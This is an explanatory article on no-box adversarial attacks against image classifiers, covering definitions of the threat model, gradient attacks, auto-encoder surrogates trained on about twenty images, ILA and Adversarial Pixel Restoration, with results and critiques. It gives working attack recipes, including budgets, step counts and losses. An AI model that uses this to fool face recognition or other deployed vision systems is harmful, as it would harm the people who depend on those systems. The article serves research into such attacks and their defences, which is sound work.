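# No-box adversarial attacks with surrogate models trained on a handful of images

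## The attacker who cannot query the model and has only a few images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, mislabels it. The picture usually looks much the same to a person. Researchers have studied such images since about 2013, mostly on classifiers built from deep neural networks (DNNs). Their concerns include attacks on face verification and on the systems self-driving cars use to read traffic signs.

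Most ways of making an adversarial image require some access to the classifier under attack, the victim model. In a no-box attack, the attacker cannot see the victim's parameters, send it images, or use its training data, but does have a few images of the right general kind. The attacker trains a small surrogate model on these and makes an adversarial image against it, hoping that the image will fool the victim too. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, concluded from experiments with twenty images or fewer that keeping a model and its training data confidential, and limiting queries, would no longer be an adequate defence.

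### How an attacker alters an image

To a computer, a colour image is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. An attack normally limits how far any one of these numbers may move, and this limit is the perturbation budget, ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the left side stands for the largest change to any single number. Authors state ε in two units. Some scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, others keep the usual range of 0 to 255, so a budget of 0.1 is the same as 25.5/255, and a budget of 16/255 is about 0.063. The difference between budgets is not a detail. When Li and colleagues cut theirs from 0.1 to 0.08, the average accuracy of their victims under the best attack rose from 31.26% to 43.11%. They also noticed that a budget of 0.1 could leave visible artefacts, somewhat like moiré patterns, so "imperceptible" is a generous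 word at that end of the range.

Standard attacks use a gradient to choose how to change the image. A classifier h has a loss, L(h(x), y), which is small when h gives image x its correct label y and large when it does not. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and an attacker who has the model can compute it in one backward pass.

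The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(h(x), y)).

Every pixel value moves up or down by the whole budget, whichever way raises the loss.

The iterative version (I-FGSM) starts at x₀ = x and repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(h(xₜ), y))).

It recomputes the gradient each time, and the clip operation pulls any value that has strayed too far back inside the budget.

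Projected gradient descent (PGD), as most authors use the name, applies the same update from a random starting point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + u, with every entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε.

The names I-FGSM and PGD overlap. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes I-FGSM as a use of projected gradient descent, while the PGD of Li and colleagues adds randomness at every step.

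Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to make it assign a particular one, which is harder.

### Surrogates and transfer

All three formulas contain the gradient of h, so the attacker needs a model whose parameters they can read. When they have no access to the victim model, they compute the gradient on a surrogate and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial images made on one model to fool another.

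*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial images transfer from one model to another, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues gives an idea of the usual loss. They altered 10,000 test images using a one-step attack similar to FGSM, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The classifier Inception v3 had an error rate of 69.6% on images made using Inception v3 itself and 43.8% on images made using a close relative, Inception v4.

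An attack that fools the surrogate more often can fool the victim less often. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which iterative attacks caused more errors than one-step attacks on the model they were computed on, but transferred at lower rates. This is probably because many small steps exploit quirks specific to the surrogate. One common remedy is to attack several surrogates at once and keep only the changes that fool all of them. Poor transfer is a worse problem for an attacker with twenty images, because a surrogate trained on so few has more quirks of its own.

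### From full access to no images at all

With full, or "white-box", access, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can apply the formulas above directly. Researchers use this setting mainly to find a model's weakest points, because few owners publish the parameters of a system they want to protect.

An attacker with query access sees only the victim model's inputs and outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel value up and down and comparing the victim's confidence scores. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that a single gradient for Inception v3 would take 536,406 queries this way, two for each of the 268,203 values in a three-colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. Their method updates small batches of pixels instead, and later methods need far fewer queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu and colleagues (2025) note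 reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but they found such attacks less effective against real cloud services than the research literature suggests. The attacker can also train a surrogate on the victim's outputs. "Data-free" attacks, such as the one Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe in *KOEnsAttack*, work this way. They need no training data, but they are not no-box attacks because they query the victim to train a surrogate that imitates it.

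A standard transfer attack uses no queries, but its surrogate is trained on a large dataset, usually the victim's own training set. Researchers can get such a surrogate easily because most experiments use ImageNet, a public dataset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and anyone can download a classifier trained on it. To attack a company that trains on private data, the attacker would have to find or build a comparable dataset.

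An attacker who has neither the large dataset nor any model trained on it is limited to a small set of images and whatever surrogate can be trained on them. If the attacker has only the picture to be altered, there is nothing to train a surrogate on, and the added pattern has to be made without any model.

This order is partly a convention. An attacker with query access may have no data, and one with the victim's entire training set may be unable to query the model, so neither is clearly weaker than the other. Each step below these two only takes capabilities away from the attacker.

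### What authors mean by "no-box"

The term "no-box" goes back to Chen and colleagues, whose own method depends on queries. They described the no-box setting as the most challenging interpretation of "black-box" but did not pursue it. In this setting, the attacker has labeled benign images but knows nothing about the victim model and may not query it. They wrote that research in this setting would mainly be about transfer from a network the attacker had trained. They did not limit the number of images or say whether the images could come from the victim's training set.

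In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues formalised a similar attacker, which they called the non-interactive black-box adversary. This attacker sends no queries but knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, and may draw any number of examples from the distribution that the training data came from. They included knowledge of the procedure because they were testing defences built into training, and did not want a defence to look good merely because the attacker did not know about it. Their experiments were standard transfer attacks that went further than the definition by giving the attacker the victim's actual training data.

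In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) shortened "non-interactive blackBox" to "NoBox", so the term has two origins. Their attacker knows a class of models that includes the victim, has a reference dataset similar to the victim's training data, and can train a representative classifier from the class. The class can be as narrow as the victim alone or as wide as all networks of a certain general design, so the definition covers very different amounts of knowledge. Bose and colleagues considered their data requirements weak because the attacker doesn't need the exact training set, but someone with only twenty images would find them hard to meet.

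Li and colleagues, also in 2020, made scarcity part of the definition. They credit Chen and colleagues with coining "no-box", and add that to their knowledge nobody had studied a practical attack of this kind. Their attacker has only a small number of labelled images from the same problem domain, without queries, the victim's parameters, a large training set or a model pre-trained on one. Most of their experiments use at most twenty images from two categories, including the image to be altered. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue for a cap on the number of images in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*. They reason that an attacker with as many images as the victim's owner could train a surrogate much like the victim, which would make the ban on using the training data meaningless. Their own limit was looser, at 1,000 images for most experiments. They also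 required that the victim be likely to classify the images correctly, since attacking an image it already misclassifies is pointless.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) dispute this usage in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*. They argue that a no-box attack should not depend on any model, including the attacker's own, or on the distribution of the training data. By that standard, Li and colleagues had attempted one only "in a loose sense". The objection is partly justified, because collecting even a few suitable images may be impossible in security-sensitive settings. But the stricter definition also excludes surrogate models, so it leaves out the question of how effective a poor surrogate can be.

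The most recent usage allows the attacker far more images. *PGA* (2026), short for "Prior-free Generative Attack", is set in the "practical no-box scenario", in which the attacker has only limited unlabelled images. "Limited" here means 4,000 images, or 2,000 in a harder test, which is at least a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues allowed, though without the labels. Others work under similar conditions but don't use the term "no-box". In *AGS*, Wang, Guo and Wang (2024) train a surrogate from scratch on unlabelled images from outside the victim's domain, and call this a practical black-box attack.

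All the definitions in the table below forbid queries and access to the victim's parameters. They differ in the rest.

| Definition | Known about the victim | Images allowed | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Nothing | Labelled images, no stated limit | Trained by the attacker |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2017 | Architecture and training procedure | Any number from the same distribution | Trained by the attacker |
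| Bose and colleagues, 2020 | A class of models that includes it | A dataset similar to its training data | A classifier from the known class |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Its problem domain | About 20, labelled | Trained on those images |
| Sun and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing | A limited number that it probably classifies correctly | Trained on those images |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing | Only the image to be altered | None |
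| *PGA*, 2026 | Nothing | A few thousand, unlabelled | Trained on those images |

In a no-box attack, the attacker cannot query the victim model and has no access to its parameters, its training data, or any model trained on that data. This working definition fits the experiments from Li and colleagues onward, but it reveals little about how many images the attacker had or whether they were labeled.

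### Training a surrogate on very little

A large network can memorise twenty labelled images without learning anything that helps it classify new ones. When Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on so few images, the networks quickly fitted the training set but did poorly on new images. No-box surrogates therefore tend to learn from tasks that extract more information from each image.

One such model is the auto-encoder. It has two parts, an encoder (Enc) that turns an image into a code, usually much smaller than the image, and a decoder (Dec) that produces an image from the code. In the classical form the output should match the input, and training minimises the average squared difference over the n available images:

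(1/n) · Σ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖².

Training a network to reproduce pictures requires no labels, but the network can learn to do this quite well without being able to tell one kind of object from another. An attack on a classifier has to disrupt the ability to tell objects apart.

Self-supervised learning tries to supply that ability, still without human labels, by making a task out of the images themselves. The attacker might rotate a picture and train the network to restore it, or cut it into tiles, shuffle them and train the network to put them back in order. To do this well, the network has to recognise some of what the picture contains. Other methods make two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and train the network to give both copies similar codes. This task has a useless solution, which is to give every picture the same code. To prevent it, SimCLR,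 a widely used method of this type, also pushes the codes of different pictures apart, while VICReg penalises codes that vary too little. SimSiam does not push codes apart. According to *PGA*, degenerate solutions are common when data are limited.

A surrogate of this kind may not produce category scores, in which case there is no ordinary classification loss to use in the gradient formulas. The attacker instead increases another quantity, such as the distance between the codes of the altered and original images.

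### How to measure the strength of an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the victim classifies correctly. Researchers compare attacks by three further figures:

- Accuracy under attack is the share of adversarial images that the victim still classifies correctly. Lower means a stronger attack.
- Attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim gets wrong.
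- The share of correct answers lost is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, divided by clean accuracy.

Accuracy under attack can be misleading when the victims differ in clean accuracy, as a comparison of two no-box attacks shows. Li and colleagues attacked SENet, an ImageNet classifier that got 90.14% of their unaltered images right and 42.36% of the altered ones. Sun and colleagues later attacked a SENet that got only 51.28% of unaltered images right, and reduced its accuracy to 6.96%. Their comparison lists the older figure of 42.36% beneath their own clean accuracy of 51.28%. The older attack removed 53% of SENet's correct answers, but this layout makes it look like 17%. The newer attack removed 86%, so it is still the stronger of the two on this victim, but by much less than the comparison suggests. Averaged over all seven victims, the newer attack removed 74% of correct answers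 and the older one removed 66%, not the 56% that the comparison implies.

The success rate has the same weakness if it includes images that the victim misclassified before the attack. Tramèr and colleagues use an error rate that includes them. By that count, an attacker who changed nothing would score 48.72% against the SENet of Sun and colleagues, and 9.86% against the other. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only on images that all their ordinary ImageNet victims classify correctly. Clean accuracy is then 100%, and the success rate equals the share of correct answers lost.

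Even the share of correct answers lost is a net figure, because an alteration sometimes corrects a wrong answer by accident, which hides some of the damage done elsewhere. *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong et al., 2026) proposes reporting these cases separately, as an "accidental correction rate".

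## Experiments with auto-encoders trained on twenty images or fewer

In the ImageNet experiments of Li and colleagues, the attacker has at most twenty labelled photographs from two categories, including the photograph to be altered. The attacker must use a surrogate trained on these photographs to create changes that fool classifiers trained on all of ImageNet. The method therefore needs a training task that suits very few images and a way to attack the unusual kind of network this task produces.

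### Why an ordinary classifier fails

The simplest surrogate would be a classifier that tells the two categories apart. Li and colleagues tried this with two common designs, VGG and ResNet, but both over-fitted, meaning they memorised the training images. On other images, VGG was right only 68.49% of the time and ResNet 63.65%, where guessing would give 50%. The usual remedies for over-fitting helped only a little. They included data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

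These classifiers were even worse surrogates. On average, the eight victim models correctly classified 87.55% of the unaltered images and 81.29% of the adversarial images made on the small classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.1, a relative drop of 7%. Reducing the budget to 0.08 barely changed the victims' accuracy, which was 81.64%.

So the attack was changing the pictures in ways that hardly affected the victims, as one would expect from over-fitting. With twenty pictures, a network can separate two categories by almost any accidental difference, such as a darker background in one group. Following the gradient then undoes that difference, but a victim trained on a million pictures does not depend on it.

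### Four tasks for an auto-encoder

Li and colleagues used auto-encoders because, in earlier work, networks that output images had captured the statistics of very small datasets well, even those of a single image. A target image gives a network many thousands of values to match, whereas a label only identifies which of two groups an image belongs to.

The auto-encoders all use the same architecture, taken from CycleGAN, a system for turning one kind of picture into another. They differ in the picture each is trained to produce.

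In plain reconstruction, the target is the input itself, so the network has no need to tell a dog from a car.

Two further tasks damage the input before the network sees it. If T is the damage, training minimises

(1/n) · Σ ‖Dec(Enc(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ‖².

For the rotation task, T turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. For the jigsaw task, it cuts the picture into four equal tiles and shuffles them. The network has to output the original picture, and neither task uses labels.

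The remaining task does use them. The attacker picks one image at random from each category as its prototype, and trains the network to output that prototype for every image in the category. If the categories are dogs and cars, every photograph of a dog should come out as the same photograph of one particular dog. Writing p(yᵢ) for the prototype of image i's category, the loss is

(1/n) · Σ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − p(yᵢ)‖².

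A network can bring this loss close to zero only by telling the two categories apart. It can then classify an image by choosing the category whose prototype is nearest to the output. The prototype networks with several decoders correctly classified 73.12% of images outside the training set this way, somewhat more than the ordinary classifiers did.

A single encoder can feed up to twenty decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes. Ten images in each category allow a hundred different pairs, which is more than enough. Adding decoders provides more supervision from the same twenty images, because a single code has to contain the information for every decoder's output.

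### How to attack a network that outputs pictures

An auto-encoder has no category scores, so Li and colleagues build them from distances. They take the squared distance between the network's output and each candidate prototype, and turn these distances into probabilities with a softmax, the function that most classifiers use for the same purpose:

p = exp(−λ·d²_right) / Σⱼ exp(−λ·d²ⱼ).

Here d_right is the distance to the correct category's prototype, and the sum runs over that prototype and the wrong ones. The constant λ sets how sharply the probability responds to distance, and was 1 in all the experiments. The attack changes the image to raise the loss, −log p, which pushes the output away from the correct prototype and towards the wrong ones.

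Suppose that, before the attack, the output's squared distance is 1 to the right prototype and 3 to the wrong one. The probability of the right category is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. A perturbation then changes the squared distances to 2.2 and 1.8. The probability falls to 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.91. The output is now nearer to the wrong prototype, so the surrogate misclassifies the image.

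Rotation and jigsaw surrogates have no prototypes, so the attack uses the original image in place of the correct prototype and images from the other category in place of the incorrect ones. The attack therefore still requires knowing which images belong to a different category, even though the training did not.

The attacker runs I-FGSM on this loss for 200 steps of 1/255 each. The result fools the surrogate but may not transfer well, so another 100 steps follow with the intermediate-level attack (ILA), which Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. Their method takes a finished adversarial image x′ and looks at how it changes the output F of one layer inside the network. It then searches, within the same perturbation budget, for a new image x″ that maximises

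(F(x″) − F(x)) · (F(x′) − F(x)).

This dot product is large when the new image changes the layer's output a lot, in roughly the same direction as the first adversarial image did. For example, if a layer outputs only two numbers and the first adversarial image changes them by (2, 1), the dot product of that change with itself is 5. A new image that changes them by (4, 1) scores 9, even though the direction is slightly different. A change of (−3, 4) is longer still but scores −2, because its direction is very different.

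Huang and colleagues reasoned that the direction of the first attack is probably not the best one for fooling other models, but is a fair guide because it transfers far better than random noise. It can therefore be worth following that direction less closely in order to make a bigger change. The budget caps the size of the change to the pixels but not to the output of a layer inside the network, so an attacker can make this trade in the layer's output.

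The ILA paper included a test on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which compared 20 steps of a standard iterative attack with 10 steps of the same attack followed by 10 of ILA. The accuracy of three other networks was 33.8%, 35.1% and 45.1% under the standard attack, and 30.6%, 30.4% and 37.7% when ILA was added. The choice of layer affected the results, and the paper proposed a way to choose it using only the surrogate. Li and colleagues instead used the output of the encoder.

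### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues drew 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, ten from each of 500 categories, and trained each surrogate on twenty of them. The eight victim models were all trained on ImageNet's full training set. The table shows the victim models' average accuracy and the share of correct answers lost, calculated from that average.

| Surrogate | Labels in training | Accuracy, ε = 0.08 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Correct answers lost, ε = 0.1 |
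|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.55% | 87.55% | – |
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 81.64% | 81.29% | 7% |
| Auto-encoder, plain reconstruction | No | 65.13% | 57.78% | 34% |
| Auto-encoder, jigsaw | No | 54.41% | 46.04% | 47% |
| Auto-encoder, rotation | No | 53.43% | 45.35% | 48% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, 1 decoder | Yes | 45.73% | 33.94% | 61% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, 20 decoders | Yes | 43.11% | 31.26% | 64% |

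At the larger budget, the best of these surrogates did slightly better than the off-the-shelf surrogate Li and colleagues used, which was trained on all of ImageNet and reduced the victim models' accuracy to 36.26%.

The averages combine victim models that lost very different amounts of accuracy. Under the best attack, the accuracy of MobileNet v2, a small network designed for phones, fell from 83.88% to 16.34%. That of PNASNet, the most accurate of the eight on unaltered images, fell from 90.36% to 45.02%.

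Li and colleagues explain the order of the auto-encoders by how well each task teaches the network to tell categories apart. The results partly support this, since accuracy under attack falls by 12 points from plain reconstruction to rotation and by another 11 from rotation to prototypes. But the largest drop in the table, 24 points, is from the ordinary classifier to plain reconstruction. Their explanation implies the opposite order, because the classifier is trained to separate the categories and the plain auto-encoder is not. The prototype networks were also only 5 to 9 points better than the classifiers at classifying new images, which seems too little to account for a gap of 50 points in the attacks.

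A more basic factor must therefore also contribute. To reproduce a picture, an encoder has to respond to edges and textures all over it, and the victim models respond to many of the same ones. Li and colleagues briefly suggest this too when they attribute the plain auto-encoder's advantage over the classifier to less over-fitting and "better modeling of image patches".

### Which parts of the method matter

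Adding decoders makes the attack slightly stronger. Li and colleagues report in their supplement that the victims' average accuracy was 33.94% with one decoder, 32.13% with five, 31.50% with ten and 31.26% with twenty. Most of the drop came with the first ten decoders, and two of the eight victims were marginally more accurate with twenty than with ten. Networks with more decoders also take longer to train.

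The attack step matters more than the last few decoders, though much less than the training task. Li and colleagues kept the surrogates with twenty decoders and varied how they attacked them:

| Attack on the prototype surrogate | Average accuracy of the victims, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| ILA alone, guided by an unaltered image from the other category | 32.47% |
| I-FGSM, then ILA | 31.26% |
| PGD, then ILA | 29.82% |

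The version with ILA alone does not use the softmax loss. The attacker feeds the encoder an ordinary photograph from the other category and pushes the code of the image under attack toward the photograph's code. The two-step method, which Li and colleagues describe as clearly superior, did better on all eight victim models, but only by 1.2 points on average. An attacker could therefore use ILA alone with little loss of effectiveness.

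They also replaced ILA with transferable adversarial perturbations (TAP), which enlarges the changes in every layer of the surrogate at once. With TAP, the prototype surrogates lowered the victims' accuracy to 28.82%, lower than with any attack in the table, while the ordinary classifiers left it at 77.39%. Because both kinds of surrogate used the same attack, this comparison rules out the possibility that the classifiers had failed only because they had been used with the wrong attack.

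A recent experiment on faces makes the trained surrogate look less necessary. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), a paper mainly about image compression, tests a version of the prototype attack on four face-recognition models. The surrogate was a small auto-encoder with about 1.38 million parameters, trained on 3,854 pictures of 400 people. Each person's prototype was the average of their pictures. The experiment measured the similarity between a recognition model's codes for the original and altered faces, which is 1 if the attack has no effect.

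At a budget of 0.1, the prototype attack reduced the similarity to 0.401. An attack that adds a high-frequency pattern, using no surrogate or training data, reduced it to 0.408. The gap was about as small at budgets of 0.03 and 0.06. An attack on CLIP, a large general-purpose image model, was much weaker, leaving the similarity at 0.636.

This experiment differed from those of 2020 in that the surrogate had almost two hundred times as many images, the victims compared faces instead of naming objects, and Li and colleagues had used single photographs as prototypes, not averages. It still shows that a surrogate can outperform a poorly matched alternative by a wide margin and offer no advantage over a fixed recipe. The 2020 baselines did not include such a recipe, so they don't show how much of the accuracy loss on ImageNet required a surrogate at all.

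### What the attack costs

The attacker uses each surrogate only for the images it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained each one for up to 15,000 steps, stopping earlier if progress stalled, and ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. Their 5,000 images required 250 surrogates for each training task, or up to 3.75 million training steps, plus 300 attack steps per image. The prototype loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might improve the attack.

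Sun and colleagues object that the method takes a lot of time and computation. *PGA* raises a similar objection to attacks that optimise each image separately, and proposes a generator that produces the altered image directly. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Altering one particular photograph takes a single training run on twenty images, which is trivial compared with training a classifier on ImageNet, but training a new surrogate for every small batch would be a real burden for someone who wants to alter a stream of new photographs.

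### Visible patterns and the reviewers' objections

In the public peer reviews from NeurIPS, which published Li and colleagues' paper, three of the four reviewers raised the size or visibility of the perturbations. One asked whether people would notice a change of 0.1. Another pointed out that the attack weakened sharply when the change was reduced from 0.1 to 0.08. A third complained that the submission contained no example images, and wrote that if the changes were noticeable, "the validity of the experiment setup will be hurt". An adversarial image is a much smaller threat if it has obviously been tampered with and a person might see it.

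The authors replied with example images and conceded that perturbations at a budget of 0.1, which produce moiré-like artefacts, could be perceptible on some of them. They also ran the attack at a budget of 0.03, as one reviewer had suggested. The victim models then averaged 77.54% accuracy against the prototype surrogates and 84.33% against the ordinary classifiers. The authors stressed that their method still outperformed the classifiers by a wide margin.

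The best attack removes 64% of the victims' correct answers at a budget of 0.1 and 51% at 0.08, but the attack at 0.03 removes only 11%. Most of the effect that made the paper notable therefore depends on changes that people can see at least some of the time. The reviewer who had asked for the smaller budget accepted that the method worked "to some extent" and raised the paper's score. The published paper and its supplement do not include the result at 0.03.

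Another objection was that the main results had no error bars, even though each surrogate starts from random values and the prototypes are also picked at random. The authors responded with standard deviations over repeated training runs, but did not say how many runs they used. Averaged over the victims, the standard deviation was about 3 points for the prototype surrogates, 4 for rotation and jigsaw, 5 for plain reconstruction and 5.5 for the classifiers.

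Given these figures, the large gaps between classifiers, plain auto-encoders and prototypes look reliable. The 0.7-point difference between rotation and jigsaw looks too small to trust, and Li and colleagues had little ground for calling rotation the best of the label-free tasks. The benefit of using twenty decoders instead of one is 2.7 points, about the same size as the spread, but it is more credible than its size suggests because all eight victim models did worse against the twenty-decoder version.

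One reviewer also asked whether the results would hold under a different limit on the perturbation. Li and colleagues tried capping the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the largest change to any one value. The victims' accuracy was 59.48% under the prototype attack and 81.37% under the attack using ordinary classifiers. Li and colleagues did not report the cap, so readers cannot compare the strength of this attack with the others.

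The most favourable reviewer, who gave a score of 9, suggested adding a comparison with one or two existing methods for a similar scenario. The published version compares the new surrogates only with the two simple baselines and the fully trained surrogate.

The conference accepted the paper. In the meta-review, the area chair asked Li and colleagues for more example images at several perturbation sizes, and the program chairs asked them to address the risk of describing a new attack without a defence. In the published version, Li and colleagues suggest defending classifiers by training them on images made by the new attack, but they report no test of this.

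The supplement also contains heat maps showing which parts of each picture one victim model, VGG-19, relied on. It tended to rely on distinctive parts of an animal's body in the unaltered pictures, and often on patches of background in the adversarial ones. Li and colleagues add that their adversarial images look very different from those made with a fully trained surrogate, which fits the idea that attacks using the two kinds of surrogate exploit different weaknesses.

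### Adversarial Pixel Restoration

In the 2020 experiments, attackers without labels did much worse than attackers with them. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*. They kept the auto-encoder, the twenty images, and the rotation and jigsaw tasks, but made the tasks harder.

An auto-encoder is difficult to train on so few images because it has far more parameters than there are images to learn from. When the researchers trained one on plain reconstruction, it quickly learned to copy its input. Rotating or shuffling the images delays this but does not prevent over-fitting. Their solution borrows from adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images to make it more robust. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained to be slightly robust make better surrogates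 than ordinary ones, but it relied on large labelled datasets.

Each training step has two halves that pull in opposite directions. In the first half, the parameters stay fixed and the image changes. A single step of at most 2/255 per value moves the image x to x′, in the direction that increases the restoration error

‖Dec(Enc(T(x′))) − x‖².

In the second half, the image stays fixed and the parameters change, to reduce the sum of three terms:

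‖Dec(Enc(T(x′))) − x‖² + ‖Dec(Enc(T(x))) − x‖² + λ · ‖Enc(T(x′)) − Enc(T(x))‖².

The first two terms train the network to restore the original picture from both the perturbed and the clean version, after T has turned or shuffled them. The third trains it to give the two versions similar codes, and λ is 1. Because the perturbation is recomputed at each step against the current network, the network cannot rely on any fragile shortcut for long. Malik and colleagues call the method a min-max scheme because one half of each step maximises the error and the other half minimises it.

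Attacking the trained surrogate also requires no labels. The attacker changes the image, now with the full budget of 0.1, to make the restoration as bad as possible. Malik and colleagues also applied their training to the prototype task with several decoders, keeping the labels and the original attack, with 200 steps of I-FGSM and 100 of ILA.

They tested on the same 5,000 images as Li and colleagues and on seven of their eight victims, all but PNASNet. They added four vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that divides a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. Each cell in the table gives the victims' average accuracy, first with surrogates trained the original way, then with surrogates trained by Adversarial Pixel Restoration.

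| Task | Seven older victims, ε = 0.1 | Seven older victims, ε = 0.08 | Four vision transformers, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 43.71% → 24.81% | 52.13% → 39.14% | 51.61% → 43.37% |
| Rotation | 43.27% → 26.87% | 51.39% → 40.37% | 51.57% → 41.08% |
| Prototypes, several decoders | 29.29% → 22.84% | 41.05% → 35.94% | 41.23% → 36.94% |

On the seven older victims, the new label-free surrogates were stronger than the 2020 surrogates that used labels. Labels still helped a little, since the prototype task, which uses them, gave the lowest figure in each column. But at a budget of 0.1, its advantage over the better label-free task shrank from 14 points to 2. An attacker with twenty relevant pictures can therefore do almost as well without knowing how the victim's owner would label them.

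However, the gains for jigsaw and rotation overstate the benefit of the new training, because the attack changed too. The older figures for the seven victims match those Li and colleagues published and came from an attack that used the softmax loss and ILA, while the new figures come from an attack on the restoration error. The prototype comparison keeps the attack the same, and the gain there was 6.5 points, still about twice the spread Li and colleagues found between training runs of their own prototype surrogates. Malik and colleagues give no error bars.

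The gains were also uneven across the vision transformers. With the rotation task, the accuracy of a small transformer (ViT-T) fell from 37.80% to 19.64%, while that of a larger one (DeiT-S) fell from 62.00% to 55.22%. The new surrogates also depend on a large perturbation budget at least as much as the old ones do. With the jigsaw task, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.08 raised the accuracy of the seven older victim models by 14 points.

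The experiments with the training procedure show that a little robustness in the surrogate helps the attack, but too much weakens it. When Malik and colleagues raised the size of the training perturbation from 2/255 to 8/255, the victims' accuracy rose from 24.81% to 35.94% for jigsaw and from 26.87% to 34.01% for rotation. The prototype task was less sensitive to this change, and its attack worked best at 4/255. Computing the training perturbation in several steps instead of one also tended to weaken the attack. A very robust surrogate barely reacts to small changes in the picture, so its gradient is of little use to the attacker.

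Leaving out the third term, which aligns the codes, worsened the results by only 1 to 3 points, so most of the benefit comes from training the network to restore perturbed pictures.

Unlike the older method's surrogates, the new ones improved with longer training. But every twenty images still needed a separate surrogate, and each training step now included an extra attack. To avoid training so many surrogates, Malik and colleagues also trained single auto-encoders on large collections of unlabelled pictures from other sources, well beyond the twenty-image limit, and used them to attack all 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

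With the rotation task and a perturbation budget of 0.08, an auto-encoder trained on 79,000 paintings reduced the older victim models' accuracy to 30.48%. One trained on 40,000 everyday photographs reduced it to 35.72%, and one trained on 50,000 pages of comics reduced it to 39.16%. The surrogates trained on twenty ImageNet photographs each had reduced it to 40.37%, so the 50,000 pages of comics were about as useful to the attacker as twenty relevant photographs.

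## Experiments that attack only the early layers of a small surrogate

The success of Li and colleagues' plain auto-encoders suggests that a surrogate works largely by responding to edges and textures as its victim does. A classifier detects these in its early layers and combines them into parts and whole objects in its deeper layers. If a few pictures are enough to learn good early layers, an attacker could train an ordinary classifier on those pictures and attack only its early layers.

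### What a network can learn from one picture

The best evidence that early layers need little data comes from a study of self-supervised learning, not attacks. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) asked how much such learning gains from a large number of images. They replaced ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images with the same number of altered crops from a single picture. The pictures they tried included a large photograph and a small drawing, both of which they chose by hand for their rich texture.

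A crop could be as small as a thousandth of the picture. The researchers rotated the picture by up to 35 degrees, flipped it half the time, changed its brightness, contrast and colours, and enlarged each crop to full size. They trained AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across an image), using three self-supervised methods. RotNet trains the network to predict which way up a picture is. DeepCluster groups pictures with similar codes and trains the network to predict each picture's group. BiGAN trains the network alongside a second network that generates pictures.

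To test a layer, they kept the trained network fixed and fitted a linear classifier to the layer's output. The classifier can only add up weighted features, and it learned from all of ImageNet's labelled images, so its accuracy shows how useful the layer's features are for telling 1,000 categories apart. The table gives the results for RotNet and DeepCluster, with the photograph as the single training image.

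| Training of the network | Images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| RotNet | 1 | 19.9% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 21.9% |
| RotNet | 1,000 | 21.0% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| RotNet | 1,281,167 | 18.8% | 31.7% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| DeepCluster | 1 | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
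| DeepCluster | 1,000 | 19.5% | 29.8% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 26.8% |
| DeepCluster | 1,281,167 | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| With labels | 1,281,167 | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

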